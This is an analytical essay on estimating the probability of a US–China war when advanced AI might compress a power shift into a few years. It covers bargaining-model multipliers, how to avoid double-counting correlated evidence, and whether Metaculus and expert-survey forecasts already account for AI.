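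Forecasters don't know c, but they can assign probabilities to a range of values and calculate the probability that c is below the limit. If every value from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely, that probability is 5.4% for the thirty-year shift and 34% for the five-year one. The multiplier m is the second probability divided by the first, about 6.3.

| Length of the shift | Cost limit | Share of cases in which war pays | Multiplier from this method | Multiplier from the ratio of speeds |
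|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.027 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0.083 | 17% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 0.141 | 28% | 5.2 | 3 |
| 5 years | 0.170 | 34% | 6.3 | 6 |
| 1 year | 0.194 | 39% | 7.2 | 30 |

The two methods agree at five years only by coincidence.

### How fragile the multiplier is

The multiplier of 6.3 depends heavily on the range of costs. If costs run only from 0 to 0.1, the slow shift leads to war in 27% of cases and the fast one in all of them, so m is 3.7. If costs start at 0.1, the slow shift never leads to war and the fast one does in 18% of cases, so no finite multiplier can describe the change. If costs start at 0.2, neither shift leads to war, and the extra risk is zero.

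The last case matters for nuclear powers. A forecaster persuaded by Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AI may put more weight on ruinous costs, but this lowers both shares by the same proportion and doesn't change m. With costs spread from 0 to 1, for example, the shares halve to 2.7% and 17%, and m is still 6.3. So the forecaster has to account for deterrence through a lower h or a smaller share of commitment-problem wars.

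AI could also change the value of what the two states are fighting over. In the trade model, barriers shrink the resource that the states divide, which may weaken the declining state's reason to fight. AI might do the opposite by making the resource larger. If AI doubled the value of what was in dispute and left the damage from war unchanged, that damage would fall from 0.2 to 0.5 of the value to 0.1 to 0.25. The five-year shift would then lead to war in 47% of cases instead of none.

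The choice of slow shift as a baseline matters as much as the costs. The five-year shift has an m of 2.1 relative to a 20-year shift and 32 relative to a 34-year shift. For baselines of 35 years or more, the ratio is undefined because the condition no longer holds for any value of the costs. The size of the shift has a similar effect. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 over five years, in the middle of the fast scenario, leads to war in 14% of cases, while the same rise over 30 years never does.

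The calculations so far use Powell's condition. In Fearon's version, where the rising state takes as much as it can, the condition for war is met in 53% of cases for the thirty-year shift and 100% for the five-year one, so m, the ratio of the two, is only 1.9. Those shares are far too high to describe the past, but they show that speed can matter less when bargaining is harsher, because slow shifts are already dangerous.

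For the same reason, 34% is not the chance of war. Powell cautions that meeting the condition in a model doesn't establish that the mechanism is at work in a real case, which depends on how well the model fits. Chadefaux models deals in which states limit their own power, and such deals would lower both shares. The ratio is more reliable than either share as long as these deals are about as common in fast shifts as in slow ones, though a fast shift leaves less time to negotiate one.

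The units also differ, since the shares are chances per shift and h is a rate per year. In the example, the condition is easiest to satisfy at the start, when the whole shift lies ahead, so a declining state that is going to fight does so early. A decade that includes the start therefore contains nearly all of the shift's risk, and comparing two such decades gives the 6.3. But h averages over all the decades of past transitions, and only one decade in three of a thirty-year shift includes the start. The average decade of the slow shift has a risk of about 1.8%, and the fast shift is 19 times as dangerous as that average decade.

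Depending on these choices, m could range from about 2 to 20 for a large shift that AI compresses into five years. The historical studies, which covered much slower shifts, do not rule out values below 1.

### Scaling only part of the rate

Let s be the share of the war rate that comes from commitment problems, and let q be the chance that a fast shift comes and leaders expect it. (Here q is a probability, not the annual rate.) If no fast shift comes, or leaders don't see it coming, the rate stays at h. If one comes and they do, the commitment-problem part becomes m × s × h, and the rest stays at (1 − s) × h. The two parts add up to h × [1 + s(m − 1)]. Weighting the two possibilities by their chances gives a combined factor of about

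1 + q × s × (m − 1).

With s = 0.3, q = 0.3 and m = 6, the factor is 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.45. This raises an annual rate of 0.8% to 1.16%, and the ten-year risk from 7.7% to 11%. Applying the same m to the whole rate gave a ten-year risk of 39%. Together, s and q reduce the increase in the annual rate to 9% of what m alone would produce, so they deserve at least as much attention as m.

### What value should s take?

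The motives of leaders who started past wars suggest a low s. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security*, examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or aspiring ones. Security was responsible for 19 of them (20%), none of which was associated with a power transition. Standing, a country's rank in the eyes of others, was a primary or secondary motive in 62.

Even 20% may be too high, because many wars in Lebow's security category involve no shift in power. Lebow explains in *The Past and Future of War* that the category is deliberately broad and covers any war to preserve a state's territory, independence or regime.

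But a motive for war is different from an obstacle to a deal. Two states can quarrel over standing and fail to settle because neither trusts the other to keep a promise. Powell (2006) also describes a commitment problem that no list of motives would include, in which the thing in dispute is itself a source of future bargaining power, like the Golan Heights in 1967. Taiwan could be such a case. Rendall and colleagues note that it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so conceding the island might shift power further.

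The value of s, the share of the war rate caused by commitment problems, also has to match the rate it is applied to. Suppose the old rate was 2% a year, with 0.4 points caused by commitment problems and 1.6 by everything else, so that s was 0.2. Lebow argues that winning a war no longer raises a country's standing, so wars for standing should become rarer. If the 1.6 points fell to 0.4 and nothing else changed, the total would be 0.8% and s would rise to 0.5. Lebow also expects the security fears of great powers to decline, which would lower s. Anything from 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable for a modern rate.

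### What value should q take?

To count toward q, a fast shift has to come within the forecast period, and leaders have to expect it early enough to act. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND paper which finds preventive attack most likely if leaders believe that advanced AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. If each of those four beliefs were 75% likely given the others, leaders would hold all four 32% of the time. Clark adds that leaders may become more frightened as they learn more about AI, so q could rise quickly.

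In one of the few published estimates, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Almost total disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. The 70% is conditional on the United States getting there alone, so if there were a 40% chance that it would be clearly on course to do so within ten years, q would be 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

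Delaney also puts 60% on China then taking action that delays American AI by at least six months. That number isn't a chance of war and doesn't belong in q, because it covers actions as mild as cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, and Delaney considers missile strikes on data centres much less likely.

Other evidence suggests a lower q. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

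A faster shift can raise or lower q. Delaney argues that a very fast takeoff might blindside China, a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage, and one lasting months to years probably leaves time to notice and respond. The added risk depends on q × (m − 1). For a five-year shift with m at 6.3 and q at 0.3, this is 0.3 × 5.3 = 1.6. A one-year shift has an m of 7.2, but if the rival were only half as likely to see it coming, the result would be 0.15 × 6.2 = 0.9, so the faster shift would add less risk.

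### Averaging probabilities instead of rates

The combined factor is a shortcut that averages the war rates of the two scenarios. The exact method is to calculate the chance of war over the whole period in each scenario and then average those chances.

Averaging annual war rates across scenarios can overstate the chance of war over a longer period. Suppose there is an even chance that war is certain this year and an even chance that it will never come. The chance of war within ten years is 50%, but averaging the rates gives 50% a year, which comes to 99.9% over ten years. This happens because the averaged rate stays at 50% after a peaceful first year, even though that year rules out the scenario in which war was certain.

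The shortcut's error is small in the main example. With the fast shift, the war rate is 2% a year and the ten-year risk is 18.3%. Without it, the ten-year risk is 7.7%. Averaging these two risks with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 10.9%, while the shortcut gives 11.0%. The error is larger with m = 20 and a thirty-year horizon, where the correct figure is 39% and the shortcut gives 48%.

The table gives the ten-year chance of war, calculated by the exact method. The rate without a fast shift is 0.8% a year, so every entry would be 7.7% if m were 1.

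| s | q | m = 0.5 | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.4% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.2% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 7.0% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.6% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 38.1% |

An m below 1 would fit MacDonald and Parent's finding that states in rapid decline retrench. It lowers the risk by at most about one percentage point, even when s and q are both high. The multiplier can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so uncertainty about m raises the forecast. If m is equally likely to be 0.5 or 6, and s and q are both 0.3, the forecast is the average of 7.4% and 10.9%, or about 9.1%.

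The table also assumes that a fast shift doesn't change the rate of wars from accidents, misjudgements and other causes. Sarah Kreps's argument for a faster transition, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that it might lower that rate. But she assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her "faster" path may still take a decade or more, and her argument may not apply to a shift of one to three years. Fogg argues that leaders would have less time to think, which suggests a higher rate. If a fast shift cut the rate of these other wars by 30%, the 10.9% would fall to 10.5%, and if it raised their rate by half, the figure would be 11.6%.

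### When the extra risk falls

The extra risk is concentrated near the start of an expected shift, which follows the logic Levy calls "better now than later". In the thirty-year example, the cost limit is 0.027 at the start of the shift and only 0.003 ten years in. With AI, the dangerous period may come before the technology has changed either army, so a forecaster who adds the risk in the year advanced AI arrives will probably add it too late.

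For short forecasts, the timing of the extra risk can matter more than m. In the fast-shift scenario, the ten-year risk is 18.3%. If the extra risk is spread evenly over the decade, the five-year risk is 9.6%. If it all falls in the first three years, the five-year risk is 15%. If it all falls after year five, the five-year risk is 3.9%, the same as with no fast shift.

Some of the extra risk may also come after the shift. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The attacker would be the leading state, acting when its advantage is near its peak and it expects others to catch up. A forecaster who finds this convincing should put part of the extra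 risk in the years after the United States pulls ahead, when China's temptation to strike first has mostly passed.

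## How can a forecaster avoid counting the same evidence twice?

The combined factor adjusts a war rate once, for the speed of an AI-driven shift. Most forecasters would also want to adjust for military build-ups, export controls and the dispute over Taiwan. Several of these are partly symptoms of the same rivalry, so multiplying by a full factor for each counts some of the evidence twice and can turn a modest risk estimate into an alarming one.

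### When a forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios

Suppose a forecaster has two pieces of evidence, A and B. Their joint likelihood ratio is

[P(A if war) ÷ P(A if no war)] × [P(B if A and war) ÷ P(B if A and no war)].

The second bracket is the ratio for B among cases where A has already appeared. Using B's ordinary ratio in its place is safe only if A and B are independent given the outcome, meaning that seeing A doesn't change the chance of seeing B, either among cases that lead to war or among cases that don't. A forecaster double-counts by multiplying the two ordinary ratios when this condition fails because the evidence overlaps.

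Suppose the odds of war are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%, and a forecaster then sees two pieces of evidence, A and B. Each appears in 60% of cases that lead to war and 30% of cases that don't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If A and B are independent given the outcome, together they raise the odds to 4 to 10, a probability of 29%. But if B appears in 90% of the war cases that have A and 75% of the other cases that have A, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2 once A has been counted, and the probability is 19%. If B added no information to A, the probability would be 17%.

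*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses an example from Wittgenstein, who imagined a man checking a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. A different paper that relied on the same wire report would provide some additional evidence, but less than a paper with its own reporter.

Overlap is harder to spot when it depends on what peace would look like. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, who tested the theorem on intelligence problems as a CIA analyst, describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The troops are weaker evidence of invasion than they seem, because earlier threats and military alerts have already ruled out the possibility that the big power means to leave its neighbour alone. The remaining alternative to invasion is heavy pressure, which would also involve moving troops,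 so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Pieces of evidence can also matter more together than separately. A fast shift adds to the risk of preventive war only if leaders expect it, so the single probability q covers both the shift and the expectation.

### How easily people miss the overlap

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people ignored double-counting, so their beliefs swung too far when they heard the same story retold. Complexity was an important part of the reason, which is an argument for writing down where the evidence overlaps.

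Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a CIA office applied Bayes' rule to the risk of an Arab–Israeli war in the mid-1970s. In one worked example, an analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days at 10%. The Israeli finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks he would be 99% likely to say this if an attack were planned and 80% likely if not, so the estimate rises to 12%. If four more ministers made similar statements and the analyst treated each one as independent evidence, the estimate would reach 24%. But if all five were repeating an agreed line, it should stay near 12%.

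The office told analysts who saw two items as overlapping to rate only one. This rule is cautious because it treats partial overlap as complete. Schweitzer also reports, as an advantage, that the formal method moved estimates away from 50–50 faster and further than the analysts' own judgement did. But counting overlapping evidence twice would also do this, and none of the hostilities the office was watching for broke out during its studies, so the method was not tested against an actual outbreak.

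A forecaster who doesn't know how much the evidence overlaps can try several values. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reviews engineering methods that interpolate between treating evidence as independent and treating it as fully dependent. A simple version is to raise the second ratio to a power between 0 (complete overlap) and 1 (independence). In the example above, a power of 0 gives 17%, one half gives 22%, and 1 gives 29%.

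### What the historical rate already contains

Historians tend to notice a power transition when power shifted quickly or tension was high, so a list like Allison's probably has few slow, quiet cases. Its war rate would then already include some of the effect of speed, and a multiplier that compares AI with a slow shift would count that part twice.

The multiplier, m, should instead compare the expected shift with the average for the reference class. In the earlier example, m was 6.3 for a five-year shift compared with a thirty-year one. If the reference class contained equal numbers of thirty-, twenty- and ten-year shifts, war would be worthwhile in 17% of its cases, compared with 34% of cases with a five-year shift, and m would be 2.0.

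A forecaster has to choose the rate and the multiplier m together. A rate for all great powers in all years covers long stretches when little power was shifting, so a forecaster can pair it with a larger m. Allison's list gives a higher rate, which the forecaster should pair with a smaller m.

The speed and size of a shift also overlap as evidence. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise use the speed of its rise as a clue, so fear of a fast rise is partly fear of a large final lead. Powell's condition avoids double counting because it combines the shift's size and duration.

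### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

One entry on Allison's list can include a very fast shift. Allison lists the First World War under Germany's challenge to Britain, with Germany as the rising state. But Levy describes German leaders who saw Germany as declining. They expected to be able to win a war against Russia alone for years to come. But Russia was due to finish its army reforms and railway modernisation by 1917, and they feared that Germany might then lose a war on two fronts against Russia and France. A shift of about three years matches the slower end of the very fast AI scenario.

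Two more wars on the list share this feature. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian railway, expanding its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. It attacked the United States in 1941, when Japan was short of resources and couldn't keep up with American economic power. Japan is listed as the rising state in both wars.

So the list already shows what very fast shifts can do, and for such wars m should reflect only how much likelier a fast shift is now than in the typical past case. Suppose five of the sixteen transitions included a shift this fast, and AI made one certain. The rate of wars from this cause would then be 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 times the list's average, even if a model comparing fast shifts with slow ones gave a much higher ratio. (The five is an assumption, because the list doesn't record speeds.)

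It is debatable how many of these wars belong in that group. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own, and asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 when it could have bought time until its army was ready. The arms race and the alliances also played a part. A war with several necessary causes can appear both in a count of wars due to fear of decline and in a count of wars due to misjudgement, so shares that a forecaster estimates separately can add up to more than 100%. A forecaster can avoid this by dividing the rate once, into shares that add up to 100%. Someone who sees an even chance that war would have come without Russia's growth could count 1914 as half a war due to fear of decline. On a list of twelve wars, counting 1914 fully instead of leaving it out raises s by only about 8 percentage points.

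A forecaster in June 1914 could have made the same mistake with current events. Starting from 3% a year and doubling the odds three times, once each for Russia's growth, the arms race and Germany's alarm, gives 20%. But Germany's alarm was largely a response to Russia's growth, as was part of the arms race. Doubling the odds only once gives 6%. War did break out, but one outcome can't show which forecast was better.

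### Adjustments that overlap with the AI race

American export controls on chips, military build-ups on both sides and the importance of Taiwan's chip factories are all partly consequences of the AI race. If a forecaster assigns a factor of 1.5 to the race and to each of these, the four factors multiply to 5.1, which raises the annual war rate from 0.8% to 4.1% and the ten-year risk from 7.7% to 34%. If the other three factors are only 1.1 each after accounting for the race, the product is 2.0 and the ten-year risk is 15%.

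Export controls need particular care because they can change the risk of war as well as be a sign of it. Zlotnick discusses a similar case from 1962, when President Kennedy publicly warned against Soviet missiles in Cuba. Such a warning is more likely if missiles are on their way, so applying Bayes' rule mechanically would raise the odds of missiles. But Kennedy probably hoped the warning would prevent the shipment. For such evidence, Zlotnick recommends asking directly how far it would move a forecaster who started at even odds.

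Export controls may be evidence of American hostility, but they also slow Chinese AI, which enlarges the power shift that China fears. A forecaster who used the expected American lead to choose m has already counted that effect on the shift, so only the evidence of hostility is left to add.

Taiwan's chips are part of the value in dispute, so a forecaster who raised that value when calculating m shouldn't add a separate factor for them. It also isn't clear that the chips make war more likely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post about AI forecasting, predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing in a shooting war, which would make the factories a poor reason to invade.

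The post also suggests that China may see the next few years as a window of opportunity, before slower growth and a demographic crisis weaken it relative to the United States. That decline would also shift power, so it belongs in the same calculation as AI. If demography lowered China's win probability by half a percentage point a year and AI lowered it by three, the forecaster should calculate a single multiplier for the combined shift of 3.5 points a year.

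### Nuclear weapons and crowd forecasts

A forecaster can count nuclear weapons twice, first by lowering the base rate and then by raising the costs of war in the bargaining model. Suppose a forecaster has cut the old rate from 2% to 0.8% a year because of deterrence, and attributes 0.24 percentage points of the 0.8 to commitment problems. Cutting the 0.24 to 0.08 because a nuclear war would be ruinous would lower the total to 0.64%, but the 0.8% already accounts for deterrence. If deterrence reduces preventive wars more than other kinds, as it may well do, the forecaster should move the 0.16 points to the other causes and keep the total at 0.8%.

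A crowd forecast of US–China war may already account for advanced AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a person combines their own information with an AI system's. When the two sources overlap, the second adds less, and a person who ignores the overlap counts the shared part twice. Suppose a crowd had reached a ten-year risk of 10.9% by the same reasoning as the earlier example, with m at 6 and s and q at 0.3. Multiplying its implied annual rate by the combined factor of 1.45 would apply the adjustment a second time and raise the ten-year risk to about 15%.

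### Leaving a factor out

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of dropping a factor because they assume something else includes it. The historical rate includes some fast power shifts, which justifies a smaller m. But none of those shifts came from machines able to do most intellectual work, so the overlap doesn't justify setting m to 1.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasts for generally assuming that any war over Taiwan would largely be about AI. China could also act for other reasons. Observers sometimes say its armed forces hope to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027, and Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, may want to take the island in his lifetime.

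Such a war would also affect AI. The post cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. A 10% chance of a war that pushed the AI shift beyond the forecast period would lower q from 0.30 to 0.27.

Forecasters can also easily leave out the evidence from events that did not happen. Schweitzer observes that analysts mostly receive news of events and changes, although continued quiet can be just as informative. When this seemed to matter, the office asked analysts how likely it was that, if an attack were coming, only the reported events would have occurred.

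### A procedure and an example

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes in four steps:

1. Write down what the base rate contains: which years, which states, roughly how fast power was shifting, and whether it already reflects nuclear weapons and the long peace.
2. Replace the average historical speed with the expected one. Do not add a factor for speed on top.
3. Adjust once per cause. Trace every further factor back to what produces it, and give it only the weight it keeps once the others are in.
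4. Build a second estimate from scenarios and explain any gap between the two.

In this example, where all the inputs are assumptions, a ten-year forecast starts from 0.8% a year, used as if it were the rate for the United States and China. The rate already reflects nuclear deterrence and the long peace, so the forecaster makes no further cut for either. With s at 0.3, commitment problems account for 0.24 percentage points and everything else for 0.56.

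Suppose the rate comes from equal numbers of thirty-, twenty- and ten-year shifts and the expected shift takes five years, so m is 2.0. If the shift comes and leaders expect it, the 0.24 rises to 0.49 and the ten-year risk is 10.0%. Otherwise the risk stays at 7.7%. With q at 0.3, the weighted average is 8.4%. A forecaster who used an m of 6.3 and then multiplied the whole rate by 1.5 for the arms race and by 1.5 again for Taiwan's chips would get 23% instead.

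The forecaster doesn't add separate factors for the arms race and the chips, because in this example both come mainly from the AI race. The dispute over Taiwan's status is much older, so it can have its own factor. If the forecaster thinks the dispute makes this pair 50% more likely to fight for reasons unrelated to commitment problems, the 0.56 becomes 0.84 and the ten-year forecast rises to 11%.

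For the second estimate, the forecaster lists scenarios for how a war could start and assigns each possible war to exactly one, so that the probabilities can be added. A Chinese attack on Taiwan that was partly a response to American AI would count as either a war over Taiwan or a preventive war over AI, but not both. If the forecaster gives 10% to a war over Taiwan for reasons other than AI, 1.5% to a preventive war over AI and 2% to an accidental war elsewhere, the total is 13.5%.

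The two estimates, 11% and 13.5%, differ because of Taiwan. A 10% Taiwan risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, more than the 0.84% in the first estimate for every cause except commitment problems. A forecaster who finds the scenario more convincing should raise the Taiwan adjustment rather than average the two totals, which would only hide the disagreement. Even close agreement would be weak confirmation, since the same person built both estimates from the same reading.

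Repeating the forecast every month can also lead to double-counting. Schweitzer's office dropped its old ratings each time and applied only a fixed span of recent evidence to the analysts' starting probabilities, which it also revised periodically. A revised starting probability will usually reflect some of the evidence in that span, so the forecaster has to remove that evidence before multiplying again.

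## Do published forecasts of US–China war already include advanced AI?

Published forecasts of a US–China war probably include some risk from advanced AI, but the best-known ones don't estimate it separately. A forecaster who starts from one of them has to work out how much AI risk it already includes before adjusting the forecast. The clues are the reasons forecasters give, the risk their numbers imply for successive periods, their answers to conditional questions, and how their forecasts change after AI news.

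### The Metaculus forecasts, period by period

The main crowd forecast comes from *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021), a question on Metaculus, a website where members give probabilities for future events and build up a track record. The forecast was 17% in June 2023, as recorded by 80,000 Hours, 9% in late 2024 (433 forecasters, with a range of 5% to 20%) and 15% in November 2025 (575 forecasters). Each later forecast covers less time before 2035, so annual war rates make a fairer comparison. They are 1.6%, 0.9% and 1.8%, respectively.

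Metaculus members also forecast the risk of war before 2027 in *Will there be active warfare between the United States and China* (2020). Their forecast was 4% in late 2024 and 2.5% in November 2025. Subtracting this near-term risk from the 2035 forecast and averaging the remainder over the later years gives the annual rate that the two forecasts imply for those years.

| Date of the forecasts | Implied rate to the end of 2026 | Implied rate, 2027 to 2034 |
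|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2.0% a year | 0.7% a year |
| November 2025 | 2.2% a year | 1.7% a year |

If forecasters expected AI to make war much more likely in the 2030s, the later rate should be higher than the near-term rate. It was lower both times, although it more than doubled within a year. That increase could mean forecasters had begun to add AI risk, but growing worry about Taiwan could also explain it. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the near-term question and "active warfare" may be a stricter test than "war".

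A single question with several dates avoids comparing forecasts from different groups of people. 80,000 Hours reports a Metaculus forecast from March 2023 for the next war between any two of the ten largest military spenders. It gave a 25% chance by 2031, 50% by 2048 and 75% by 2088. The implied annual rates are about 3.5% up to 2031, 2.4% from 2031 to 2048 and 1.7% from 2048 to 2088. A blend of high and low possible rates, as in the 80,000 Hours estimate, produces this kind of steady fall. The forecast shows no sign of a period of higher risk in the 2030s or 2040s, though dates this far apart could easily hide one that lasted only three or four years.

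### The missing risk between 2035 and 2050

In November 2025 the Metaculus forecast for a US–China war before 2050 was also 15%, from 60 forecasters. Together with the 2035 forecast, this implies no risk in the fifteen years when advanced AI might matter most. If the rate of 1.8% a year continued, the 2050 forecast would be 35%. Even if the rate halved in 2035, the forecast would be 26%.

The more likely explanation for this is that different people answered the two questions, not that they neglected AI. On another Metaculus (2024) page, 22 participants forecast war before 2035 under two conditions. They gave 5% if the United States says it would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan and 4.9% if it doesn't. One of the two has to happen, so this group's overall forecast was about 5%, compared with 15% for the larger crowd. If the 60 people who answered the 2050 question were similar to this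 group, they may have expected a 6% risk by 2035 and 15% by 2050, or a steady 0.7% a year.

A forecaster could also assign little risk to the years after 2035 because of AI, expecting one country to gain a decisive lead by then and the rivalry to end, one way or another. But this could hardly bring the risk down to zero, and probably few of the 60 reasoned this way.

The starting rate of 0.8% a year from the earlier examples would give an 18% chance of war by 2050 with no AI adjustment, so the 2050 forecast of 15% leaves no visible room for one. These forecasters either left AI out or thought the other risks were unusually low. The 2035 forecast is eight percentage points above the 7% that the same rate would give by then. The difference could come from Taiwan, AI or both, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

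### The reasons that forecasters give

When forecasters publish their reasons, those reasons are the most direct evidence of what a forecast takes into account. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported the median forecasts of a team of Metaculus Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus describes as its most accurate 2%. The team gave a 19% chance that a US–China air or sea incident would kill military personnel before 2028. It reasoned that both countries were becoming more active in the South China Sea, but that more of the aircraft were drones, whose loss kills nobody, and that tension might make both sides more careful.

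They also gave a 27% chance that Chinese troops would enter contested territory and fight there, with at least five deaths. They started with how often such clashes had happened, including on the Indian border, then adjusted for recent events such as Russia's poor results in Ukraine.

The project was about AI, and the same forecasters estimated a 20% chance that the United States would put neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. Their estimate for China was 15%. But their published reasons for expecting clashes don't include an AI race. Since they were already thinking about AI, they had good reason to mention a race if they thought it mattered before 2028, so their forecast of clashes probably includes almost no risk from AI. They also made it two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

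80,000 Hours calls AI a major risk factor and warns that it could lead to a preventive war, but gives no separate figure for AI in its forecast of about a one-in-three chance of any great power war before 2050. It supports that forecast with the historical calculation described earlier, which gives 22%, and with Metaculus forecasts from 2023. The gap between 22% and one in three can't be read as the AI adjustment, because the calculation covers major wars while the overall forecast covers "some kind of war between great powers". 80,000 Hours also calls anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades, a range consistent with either a large AI effect or none.

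AI can also be a reason to expect peace. Yan (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, expects the rivalry to move into cyberspace, digital technology and AI, with little risk of direct war by 2035. Yan, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that each side deters the other better as China's forces catch up, and that rivals of similar strength misread each other less because they tend to copy each other's strategies. He also thinks both governments have reason to agree on rules for AI, because an AI system that acted against human wishes could do as much damage as a nuclear winter. He compares the rivalry to the Cold War, which he argues was more dangerous before the United States and the Soviet Union reached a rough balance.

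This is nearly the opposite of Organski's theory, in which war becomes most likely as the challenger draws level. The forecast also assumes that the gap narrows. Yan blames the danger of the 2025 trade war on American leaders' confidence that they were much stronger, so by the same reasoning war would become more likely if AI widened the American lead. The forecast therefore includes AI but leaves out the fast shift that a speed multiplier is meant to capture. It also covers only 2035, so it could be correct even if 2029 is dangerous. By Yan's own scoring, 82.3% of an earlier set of ten-year predictions were accurate.

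Other forecasts list the events that could start a war, so it is easy to check whether they include AI. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) combines expert forecasts in a Bayesian network, which links events through the chance of each given the others. It estimates a 1.3% chance of a US–China nuclear exchange by 2030, close to the 1% that 28 Metaculus forecasters gave for nuclear conflict among the United States, China and Taiwan. The estimate rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and falls to 1.1% if it doesn't.

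Hu and colleagues put the chance of a large military conflict across the Taiwan Strait by 2030 at 11%, with a 36% chance that Beijing would then gain control of the island. Their eight trigger scenarios also include clashes in the South China Sea, war in Korea and nuclear testing, but none involves AI. Experts who thought an AI race would make Beijing more likely to move against Taiwan could still have given higher estimates for that reason, but the effect is probably small over such a short period.

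The analysts who have studied AI and war most closely tend not to give numerical probabilities. Burdette and Demelash judge preventive war over AI unlikely, and the essays by Kreps and colleagues discuss the dangers of an AI race qualitatively. Lynch thinks the United States can deter a war over Taiwan in the 2020s, and mentions AI as one of the technologies that American export restrictions affect.

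### Surveys that ask about war and AI separately

In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 experts about the next ten years. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. More than 40% expected another world war, and 43% of those thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

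These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every expert thought an attack 55% likely and answered yes, the share would be 100%. The upward trend is more useful than the level, and so is the rise from 15% to 21% in the share who "strongly agree" that China will attack.

In the same survey, 58% expected AI to match or exceed human abilities at any task by 2036. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28% must have expected both this and an attack on Taiwan. The report presents the two findings separately, so it doesn't show whether people who expected advanced AI were also more likely to expect war. That comparison would be easy to make, and Aylward and colleagues made a similar one for American alliances. Among those who expected the United States to be the leading military power, 70% thought the alliances would survive, compared with 49% of those who expected another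 country to lead. A link between the AI and war answers might only mean that some people expect dramatic change of every kind, but the absence of a link would suggest that the war answers include little risk from AI.

Other answers suggest that few respondents had a runaway American lead in mind. Asked which country would lead in technological innovation, 47% chose the United States and 44% China, and 58% expected China to have the strongest economy. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), 231 of the respondents were American and one was a Chinese citizen. The survey is therefore a poor guide to Beijing's expectations, on which q depends.

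### A war over Taiwan could come first

A forecast can reasonably leave out AI if the war it describes would come too early for AI to cause it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes prices from the prediction market Manifold that imply a 22% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. The writer thought 22% was a little high and had bet accordingly. Some forecasters known for predicting very fast AI progress now expect superintelligence in the 2030s. If they're right, most of the risk in these prices is unrelated to AI, and a forecaster can add an AI adjustment for the later years with little danger of double-counting.

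The same post points out that AI forecasters also leave out war. It notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't mention the possibility of a conflict in its overall forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post written during the war with Iran, describes a scenario in which economic warfare during a conflict over Taiwan ends the American AI boom and China takes the lead by 2030. The post gives no probability for this scenario, but anyone who combines a war forecast that ignores AI with an AI forecast that ignores war will get both the size and the date of the power shift wrong.

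An invasion of Taiwan would become a US–China war only if American forces fought. If the chance of an invasion before 2035 is at least 37%, and every US–China war would begin with one, the Metaculus forecast of 15% implies that American forces would fight in at most about 41% of invasions. The two forecasts come from different crowds, so this is only a rough check.

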